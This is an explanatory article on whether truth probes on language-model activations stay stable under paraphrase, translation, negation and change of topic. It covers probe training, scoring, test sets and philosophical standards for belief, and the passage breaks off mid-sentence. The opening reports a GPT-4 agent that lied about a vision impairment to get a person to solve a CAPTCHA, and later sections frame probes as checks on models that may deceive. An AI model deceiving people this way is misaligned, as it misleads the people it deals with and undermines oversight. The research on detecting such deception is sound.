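# Stability of truth-probe readings under paraphrase, negation, translation and change of topic

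## What is a truth probe, and when should its reading stay the same?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. Truth probes are appealing partly because one that worked would not depend on what the model writes, which can be a poor guide to the information inside the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot.

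High accuracy alone does not show that a probe does this. The true and false sentences in a training set can differ in vocabulary, length or plausibility, and a classifier will use any difference that separates them. Researchers therefore test probes on altered sentences. Rewording or translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true, while negating it does. If the probe tracks something like a belief about the fact, its output should stay the same after rewording or translation and flip after negation.

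### From a sentence to a reading

A language model first splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, each layer working from the previous one's output. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations after the embedding step. A truth probe usually takes one of them as input.

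Most researchers take the activations at the final token, usually the full stop. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also based the choice on an experiment. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then swapped in, one at a time, activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Swaps at the last word and the full stop pushed the output strongly towards "TRUE". For that model they chose layer 15 at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered mainly by what that word was, so true and false sentences ending in "China" fell into one cluster.

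The choice of layer is less settled, and a result from one layer may not hold at the next. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer. They found that true and false statements of simple facts about cities become almost perfectly separable by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while arithmetic statements become separable much later.

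Given an activation h, a linear probe needs only a vector w of the same length. It subtracts the average training activation from h, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The sum is a score, w·h, and the logistic function converts it to a probability:

p = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The result, p, is the probe's reading for the statement. The vector w is the truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises the reading, and the points where w·h = 0 form a flat boundary between the "true" side and the "false" side.

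The probe is deliberately simple so that it can do little computation of its own. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed such probes as a way to study the layers inside a neural network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probes were doing the work themselves by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe that had perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in the trained model dropped to chance or slightly above it, which shows that the separation came from the model's training.

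### Three ways to find the direction

Logistic regression is the usual method. It takes statements labelled y = +1 if true and y = −1 if false, and finds the w that minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h))), normally with a penalty on large weights. A statement far from the boundary on the correct side adds almost nothing to this loss, while one on the wrong side adds more the farther it is from the boundary.

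Marks and Tegmark point to a weakness. Suppose the statements also vary in some other feature, and the direction for that feature is not perpendicular to the one for truth. Logistic regression will tilt w to keep the other feature from interfering. The tilt helps classification, but w no longer points along the direction in which the model represents truth. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, involves no search at all. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

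w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

When the test data are of the same kind as the training data, the probe corrects for how the features vary together, which restores the useful tilt. On new kinds of data, it uses the plain difference.

In the larger models the two methods classify about equally well, but their directions had different effects on the model's output when Marks and Tegmark added w to the activations of false Spanish–English translation statements in LLaMA-2-13B. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, a logistic regression direction fitted to city statements scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore have different directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separately define the vector that marks the boundary between true and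 false and the vector along which to shift an activation from one to the other. The two vectors coincide only if truth is uncorrelated with the other features.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes–no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version of each pair was true. Later studies often pair a statement with its negation instead. Burns and colleagues then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the answer word itself. Finally they searched for a probe whose readings p⁺ and p⁻ on the two versions minimise

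[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two readings add up to 1. Readings of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it perfectly and are useless, which is why there is a second term, the confidence loss. It charges that pair 0.25 and a pair with readings of 0.9 and 0.1 only 0.01. The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe could bring it to zero by giving 0 to everything, and for such a pair the consistency loss is 1.

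The CCS loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If every reading p is replaced by 1 − p, the loss stays the same for any pair of readings that adds up to 1. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both labellings and kept the better one. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

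Schouten and Bloem later found that the confidence term does more than block the 0.5 solution. They blocked that solution by fixing the length of w and discarding directions in which the training data do not vary, then trained on the consistency term alone. Accuracy on city statements fell from 99% to 67%. Their explanation is that along a direction where activations barely vary, every reading is near 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1 whether or not the direction tracks truth. Readings that add up correctly are therefore easy to get unless they must also spread out. Because CCS trains for this property, finding it afterwards on the same kind of pair is not independent evidence about the model.

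### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a truth probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means that every true statement gets a higher reading than every false one, and guessing would give 0.5.

An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every false statement ranks above nearly every true one, so the probe separates the two groups but in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of w would turn an AUROC of 0 into 1 but leave 0.5 unchanged. Poulis and colleagues applied a probe fitted to plain city statements to the negated versions and found an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The activations in those layers therefore carried information that distinguished true negated statements from false ones.

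*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, not how often it classifies statements correctly. If two true statements have readings of 0.95 and 0.90 and two false ones have 0.80 and 0.70, the AUROC is a perfect 1, yet a cut-off at 0.5 would label all four true. Such a probe could score 1 among affirmative statements and 1 among negated ones even if its readings for a statement and its negation added up to 1.6 rather than 1. A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.96 for a truth direction fitted once on the model Qwen3-32B and applied unchanged inside 15 models. With a cut-off that let through only 1% of false statements, the direction missed half of the true ones in the median model.

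Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well a classifier could do from simple inputs alone. For truth probes, the relevant baseline is the wording floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier that gets the statement's words but no activations. This floor can be above 0.5. If it is 0.78, a probe that scores 0.80 adds little.

### The standard test sets

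Much of the evidence comes from sets of simple statements that Marks and Tegmark built. Each set follows one template, so its sentences differ mainly in what they claim. The examples below come from these sets or follow their templates.

| Set | Example | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| `neg_cities` | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | true |
| `sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
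| `neg_sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true |
| `larger_than` | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| `smaller_than` | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| `cities_cities_conj` | It is the case both that the city of Lima is in Peru and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| `cities_cities_disj` | It is the case either that the city of Lima is in Peru or that the city of Baghdad is in China. | true |

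The construction removes several surface cues, meaning features of the wording that correlate with the truth label. False countries in `cities` appear in proportion to their frequency in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole is true half the time. In the disjunctions, each half is independently true with probability of about 0.29, which also makes the whole true half the time.

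The negated sets also help distinguish truth from plausibility. The truth of a statement correlates with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text at 0.85 in `cities` and 0.95 in `sp_en_trans`, but at −0.63 and −0.89 in the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that detects likely text would therefore do well on the affirmative sets and badly on the negated ones.

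Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on less clean datasets from earlier studies. One dataset labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, and low accuracy on sentences like that may be due as much to the labels as to the probe.

### What each change should do to a reading

Write p for the reading on "The city of Lima is in Peru."

| Change | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
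| Paraphrase | Lima is a Peruvian city. | the reading stays at p |
| Translation | La ville de Lima se trouve au Pérou. | the reading stays at p |
| Negation | The city of Lima is not in Peru. | the reading becomes 1 − p |
| Conjunction | Lima is in Peru and Baghdad is in China. | the reading falls in a range that the readings on the two parts determine |
| Change of topic | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | the reading may be anything; the probe's accuracy stays the same |

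The first two rows describe invariance, and the third describes negation consistency. Researchers can check these rows and the conjunction row without knowing which statements are true, because the checks only compare readings with one another. The last row needs true-or-false labels, because the truth of a statement about Lima doesn't constrain the truth of a statement about sixty-one. Transfer is the probe's performance on a kind of statement absent from its training data.

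The labelled test is necessary because a probe that gave 0.5 to every sentence would pass the first three rows. The table also applies only if the altered sentence means what the experimenter intended, and sometimes it unexpectedly doesn't. For example, translating "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'chair'" word for word into Spanish produces the empty statement that "silla" means "silla".

### Frozen probes and retrained probes

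Testing a probe on altered statements can mean two different experiments. In a frozen-probe test, researchers fit w to the original statements and apply it unchanged to the altered ones. In a retrained-probe test, they fit a new w to some of the altered statements and score it on held-out altered statements.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) most clearly distinguish a change in the model's representation of truth from a probe's failure to transfer. They added typos, scrambled the word order, inserted negations and translated statements into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on each version. When performance fell, they attributed the drop to the model's representation of truth, not to the old probe. They argue that testing a trained probe on new data reveals nothing about how generally a model can use its knowledge. That claim is too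 strong when the trained probe succeeds on the new data, because if one fixed direction separates true from false statements in both datasets, the model must represent the difference similarly in both.

Their objection does hold for a frozen probe that fails. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely above guessing, while a probe fitted to lists of five reached 0.82. The activations did separate true from false statements on the longer lists, but along a direction the first probe had not learned.

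Results from retraining can also be ambiguous, because a new probe can rely on a surface cue in the altered set or fail for lack of good training data. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained directly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, generally did worse on it than frozen probes fitted to simple factual statements.

### The truth of what a model reads and the correctness of what it writes

A second confusion arises because two lines of work use the phrase "geometry of truth" for probes trained on different labels. Marks and Tegmark study declarative sentences that the model reads. They explicitly exclude question answering, because by their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead let the model write an answer, had another model compare it with a reference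 answer, and trained a probe to predict the verdict. They also describe the Marks and Tegmark study as one of correct and incorrect answers.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), for example, trains probes on activations from a model that is judging programs, with separate labels for whether the program is correct and whether the model's verdict on it is correct. When the model rightly rejects a faulty program, the first label is "incorrect" and the second is "correct". If the model never misjudged a program, the second label would always be "correct".

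The two quantities can also have different causes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's coming answer will be right. Early in the model's reasoning, these probes add little across questions after accounting for each question's difficulty. The truth of "The city of Lima is in Peru" does not depend on difficulty. A direction fitted to true and false statements therefore might not rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tests whether it does.

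A truth probe and a probe for the correctness of a model's answers should also respond differently to negation. A model that knows Lima is in Peru will correctly answer both "Is Lima in Peru?" and "Is Lima not in Peru?", so the correctness probe should give a high reading both times. The truth probe should give a high reading for the statement "Lima is in Peru" and a low one for "Lima is not in Peru".

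## Why would stable readings suggest that a probe tracks belief?

The expected results for paraphrase, translation and negation follow from how philosophers usually describe belief, as an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence means rather than how it is worded. "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima se trouve au Pérou" express the same proposition. Sentences can also share concepts but express different propositions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could be active in an AI system whether it represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

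The argument from stable readings to belief has four steps:

1. A belief concerns what a statement says, not how someone words it.
2. If an internal state carries a model's belief about a statement, and a probe reads that state, the reading should stay the same when only the wording changes and flip when a negation reverses the meaning.
3. Surface cues usually don't follow this pattern.
4. Readings that do follow it are therefore evidence that the probe tracks belief.

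The argument depends on the model recognising when two wordings mean the same thing. A person who knows where Lima is but reads no French has no opinion about a French sentence giving its location, and a model may also miss the meaning of a translation. The rewording must also not change the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals. If a rewording hints that the sentence comes from a novel, a different reading may correctly reflect a different belief.

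Some changes also leave surface cues intact. A probe that gives a high reading to any sentence containing both "Lima" and "Peru" would pass a paraphrase test on "Peru is the country where Lima lies" but fail a negation test, because "Lima is not in Peru" also contains both names. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a probe tracks belief when a probe that doesn't track belief would be less likely to pass.

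### How much a passed test counts

A likelihood ratio measures this value. It divides the chance that a truth-tracking probe passes the test by the chance that a surface-cue probe passes it. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | tracks truth) / P(pass | uses a surface cue)

Suppose, for illustration, that a truth-tracking probe passes a negation test 90% of the time and a surface-cue probe passes it 10% of the time. If a probe passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the probe tracks truth, a probability of 20%, should move to odds of 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the probe fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the probability drops to about 3%.

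Now suppose that a truth-tracking probe passes a simple paraphrase test 95% of the time and a surface-cue probe passes it 90% of the time. The ratio is only about 1.06, so a pass raises the researcher's probability that the probe tracks truth from 20% to 21%. The failure rates are 5% and 10%, so a failure would halve the odds and lower the probability to 11%. When both kinds of probe usually pass, a failure therefore changes the probability more than a pass does.

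Ten passes with a ratio of 9 each would multiply to about 3.5 billion if the tests were independent, but similar tests are not independent. Imagine a probe that responds to how probable the text is and reverses its reading whenever the sentence contains "not". It would correctly give "The city of Paris is not in France" a low reading, because the sentence is probable text and contains "not". It would do the same for other cities, so it would pass ten negation tests on ten lists of cities. Suppose that, after one pass, a truth-tracking probe passes each further test 99% of the time and a surface-cue probe passes 95% of the time. The nine extra passes then raise the ratio only from 9 to about 13. A test on "Paris lies outside France", which reverses the meaning without "not", would provide more evidence than another list of cities.

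Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, needed a similar independence assumption to infer a language model's degree of belief from its written answers. Their statistical model multiplies the probabilities of the answers, which is valid only if only the degree of belief makes answers to the same case vary together. As a check, they added a second hidden quantity that could influence the answers, and the predictions did not detectably improve.

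A likelihood ratio also compares only two hypotheses. A probe that tracks what most people believe might pass the negation test 90% of the time, just like one that tracks the model's own belief. The ratio between those two hypotheses would then be 1, so a pass would still be strong evidence against a surface cue but no reason to prefer the model's own belief over popular opinion.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

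Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and tests of altered statements help assess only some of them.

| Standard | What it requires | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on statements the model should know | Any test with true-or-false labels |
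| Coherence | Readings on related statements fit together, and statements with the same meaning get the same reading | Paraphrase, translation, negation, compound statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects | Change of topic |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way a belief should work, to produce its output | None of these; researchers have to alter the activations |

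Accuracy comes first because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to philosopher Donald Davidson's "principle of charity". Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, without assuming the same about monetary policy. Similarly, a probe should be accurate on facts the model has had every chance to learn. Researchers can look for false beliefs once they have a method that finds the true ones.

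Coherence covers both logic and meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, although no rule of propositional logic connects them. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that the representation be rich, meaning that a method that works on two statements should also work on their conjunction. They don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't achieve it either.

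Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how close probe readings come to coherence in 12 models. Their probes gave each statement separate probabilities of being true, false or neither. They also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", and calculated the smallest adjustment that would make the readings for x, P and the conditional sentence coherent. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. Training may partly explain why the adjustments were small, because the labels on the conditional sentences followed a fixed logical rule.

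If a model stores truth along one line in activation space but swaps the "true" and "false" ends when the subject changes, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading, which fails their uniformity requirement. An AUROC near 0 on a new subject would therefore be a failure of uniformity, even though the activations separate true statements from false ones. Their definition covers subjects rather than languages, but a frozen probe that works on French statements after training on English ones meets the same kind of requirement.

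### Stable readings that carry no information

Stability is evidence that a probe tracks belief only when the probe is also accurate. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement passes paraphrase, translation and negation tests, but it cannot tell true statements from false ones. A broader coherence test would also reveal the problem, because a coherent probe would give 1 to a statement that is certain, such as "Lima is in Peru or Lima is not in Peru."

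Less extreme versions are harder to notice. Suppose a probe gives 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one, so its AUROC is 1. A paraphrase that lowers a true statement's reading by 0.03 puts it below every false one, even though the shift looks small. The size of a shift is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the gap between true and false readings, which is only 0.02 here.

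A probe's readings can also be confident without tracking truth. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one would be stable under paraphrase and perfectly consistent under negation. If half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones were true, its accuracy would be 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS, which trains probes without labels, can produce probes much like this.

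### Why coherence is too weak on its own

Many properties other than truth give coherent readings. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point with an identity. Let x be a statement and let C be the claim that people commonly believe x. For any probability function,

P(x and C) + P(not x, or not C) = 1

because the two claims are exact opposites. Readings that track "true and commonly believed" can therefore add up to 1 just as readings of truth can.

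However, the identity doesn't quite describe a negation test, which applies one property to both x and "not x". The statement "not x" is not the exact opposite of "x and C". If x is a truth that few people know, neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property would give two low readings. The probe would pass a negation test on familiar facts but fail one on obscure facts.

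Another of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, "true at world w", has no such gap. The world w is a complete way things could have been, perhaps one in which Lima is in Chile. In that world, exactly one of any statement and its negation is true, and a conjunction is true when both of its parts are. A probe that tracked truth in w would therefore pass every test of coherence. Only a test of accuracy could distinguish it from a probe that tracked actual truth, and only on statements about which w differs from the actual world. If the worlds differed only on questions that nobody has settled, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, no labelled test could distinguish the two probes.

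"Believed by most Westerners", which is also on their list, can be coherent or incoherent depending on whether the probe gives the majority view or the share of people who hold it. Suppose that one of three people believes both A and B, another believes only A, and the third believes only B. Majorities believe A and B separately, but only one person believes both. A probe that gave 1 to majority views and 0 to all others would read 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for their conjunction, which is incoherent. A probe that gave the share of people who believe each statement would read 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which is coherent. Such shares always satisfy the rules of probability if every person is consistent and has an opinion on every statement.

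Accuracy rules out some of these rivals, but not all. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear and undisputed, which excludes examples from Levinstein and Herrmann such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, truth nearly coincides with being easy to verify online, socially acceptable to assert or accepted by scientists. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. A researcher could add pictures of cows on sand, but adding statements that are true but disputed is harder, because the researcher would have to know which side is right.

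### What uniformity and use can rule out

Herrmann and Levinstein propose uniformity and use as criteria for narrowing down which property a probe tracks. Testing a probe on a new subject is another chance to find statements where truth and a rival property differ. A probe that detects claims people can easily verify online may be accurate about capital cities but fail on "The key is in the red box", when the key's location is given only in the prompt. Uniformity does little to rule out rival properties that also apply across subjects. For example, a probe that tracked public opinion could work for cities, animals and medicine, because people hold opinions about all three.

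The standard of use addresses a different problem, which is that a probe may extract information that the model does not rely on. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe may similarly turn an activation into accurate readings that play no part in what the model does.

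Experiments on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, show how to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Probes recovered the contents of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this result alone could mean that the activations merely recorded the list of moves, and that the probes learned to compute the board from it using the rules. The researchers therefore edited the activations to represent different contents for a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, which is strong evidence that it used the representation.

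Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a similar test for belief. A model reads that it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Researchers find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind on one narrow task, and found that adding a truth direction made a model label false translations "TRUE".

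Results for belief are harder to interpret than results for Othello, because how a belief affects behavior depends on the model's goals. Knowing the truth would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but they would write different things. A model that predicts human writing can also use information about what people commonly believe. Showing that the model uses a direction therefore wouldn't rule out that the direction represents popular opinion, unless the facts and popular opinion lead to different answers on the task.

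Dies and colleagues provide evidence that probe readings at least predict behaviour. They distinguish the strength of a belief P from its stability. They define stability as the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probe's reading on "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. Strength explained less than half of the variation in stability. When a user repeatedly challenged the model, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable beliefs of similar strength in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, but a probe that responded only to the wording of single sentences would be unlikely to produce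 it.

Other researchers ask for similar evidence before they apply mental terms to what a probe finds. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a probe that separates coherent from incoherent language, even though classifiers based on words or length stay near chance. The paper still reserves the word "concept" for a representation that generalizes to new rule systems, is robust across subjects and models, and plays a causal role in the model's judgments.

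### Does a belief need one internal representation?

Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs require internal representations, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Dispositionalists define belief through behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a version from Robert Stalnaker that doesn't involve directions in activation space. On his definition, people believe P if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true.

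Smith and colleagues hold a related view, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for belief but not necessary. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, although the program may have no representation of "discovered attack" and may find each one through a fresh search of possible moves. If a model's beliefs were like this, a probe might find no stable truth direction even though the model behaved consistently as if it had beliefs.

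Smolin and Wilder's experiments show how consistent models can be, judged by their behaviour alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder leave open what inside the models produces this pattern.

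These results weaken one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models. In 2024 they accepted that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, but argued that behaviour offered too little evidence. They expected the standard method of inferring beliefs from bets to fail because a language model cannot collect its winnings. When Smolin and Wilder used hypothetical bets, the strongest model they examined in detail came close to following the stated odds. Another reason still stands, which is that an internal measure could provide a check on a model's answers when people worry that it may be deceiving them.

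Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that a model might track truth with different representations for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because scattered representations would be hard for researchers to find and use. They also expect better methods to change what counts as uniform. For example, if the truth of compound sentences appears in later layers than the truth of simple ones, a method that read each kind of sentence at the right layer could be uniform even though no single probe was.

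A failed stability test is therefore weaker evidence against belief than against a single truth direction. If a model's own answers change with the wording, a probe that correctly tracked its beliefs might give changing readings too. When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, Chalmers suggests treating the case like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", the condition of people who have no definite belief on a question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses consistent answers to related questions as a sign of a robustly held belief, and larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

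## Why do some probes reverse on negated statements?

Negation produced the first well-known failure of a truth probe. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to separate true from false statements, using activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B. Their six datasets contained 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they detected something true statements have in common whatever their subject.

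However, nearly all of those statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes on LLaMA-30B, a larger Meta model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives their probes' accuracy in per cent.

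| Test set | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Without extra training, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than chance. For the extra training, Levinstein and Herrmann used every affirmative dataset plus negated statements on the subject not being tested. A probe tested on negated facts had therefore already seen the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but it still did little better than chance.

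Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different data. One feature they suggested was "true and contains no negation". That feature doesn't explain the worst results, because a probe that detected it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To score 37%, a probe has to label false negated statements as true more often than it does true ones.

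The reversal was only partial, since flipping every answer of a probe that is 81% accurate would give 19% accuracy. But accuracy can hide a reversal. If the word "not" raised every reading by the same large amount, the probe would label most negated statements true and score close to 50%, even if it ranked every false one above every true one. AUROC would reveal the reversal because it depends only on the ranking.

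### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for each of their datasets along the directions in which those activations vary most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated cleanly in both `cities` and `neg_cities`. The directions from false to true in the two datasets were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles by layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

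The effect does not require the word "not", since number comparisons, which contain no negation, behaved similarly. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for `larger_than` and `smaller_than`, while in the larger LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

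Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For the city statements, they suggest that the second feature could be close association. Paris and France are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. For the numbers, a feature for "the first number is larger" would behave the same way. If activations vary strongly only with truth, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If activations vary strongly only with association, the two directions are opposite, and if they vary strongly with both, the angle between the directions is somewhere in between.

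This explanation predicts that a probe should improve when it is trained on statements together with their opposites, because association then no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark confirmed the prediction. Adding `neg_cities` to `cities` improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish translations. That gain could just come from training on statements that contain "not". Adding `smaller_than` to `larger_than` also improved accuracy on datasets that look nothing like number comparisons, which is more informative. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly, regardless of training method.

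More accurate probes did not always have a stronger effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark used mass-mean directions to make LLaMA-2-13B label false translations "TRUE". Adding `neg_cities` to the probe's training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding `smaller_than` made the probe more accurate but lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, a drop they could not explain.

### Two truth directions in one activation

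Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put a similar idea into a formula. They model the activation for a statement as

h = μ + τ(t_G + p·t_P)

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which has the same effect whether or not the statement is negated. The vector t_P is a polarity-dependent truth direction, whose effect changes sign when p does.

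The direction t_P corresponds to the product τ·p, shown in the last column, although its name is easy to misread as referring to polarity itself.

| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

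The product is +1 in both sentences about France and −1 in both sentences about Japan. It shows whether the claim without "not" is true. For these sentences it also matches Marks and Tegmark's close association, so the two explanations largely agree.

In a training set with only affirmative statements, p is always +1, so τ and τ·p are the same number. The labels then give a probe no way to distinguish t_G from t_P. A mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, finds

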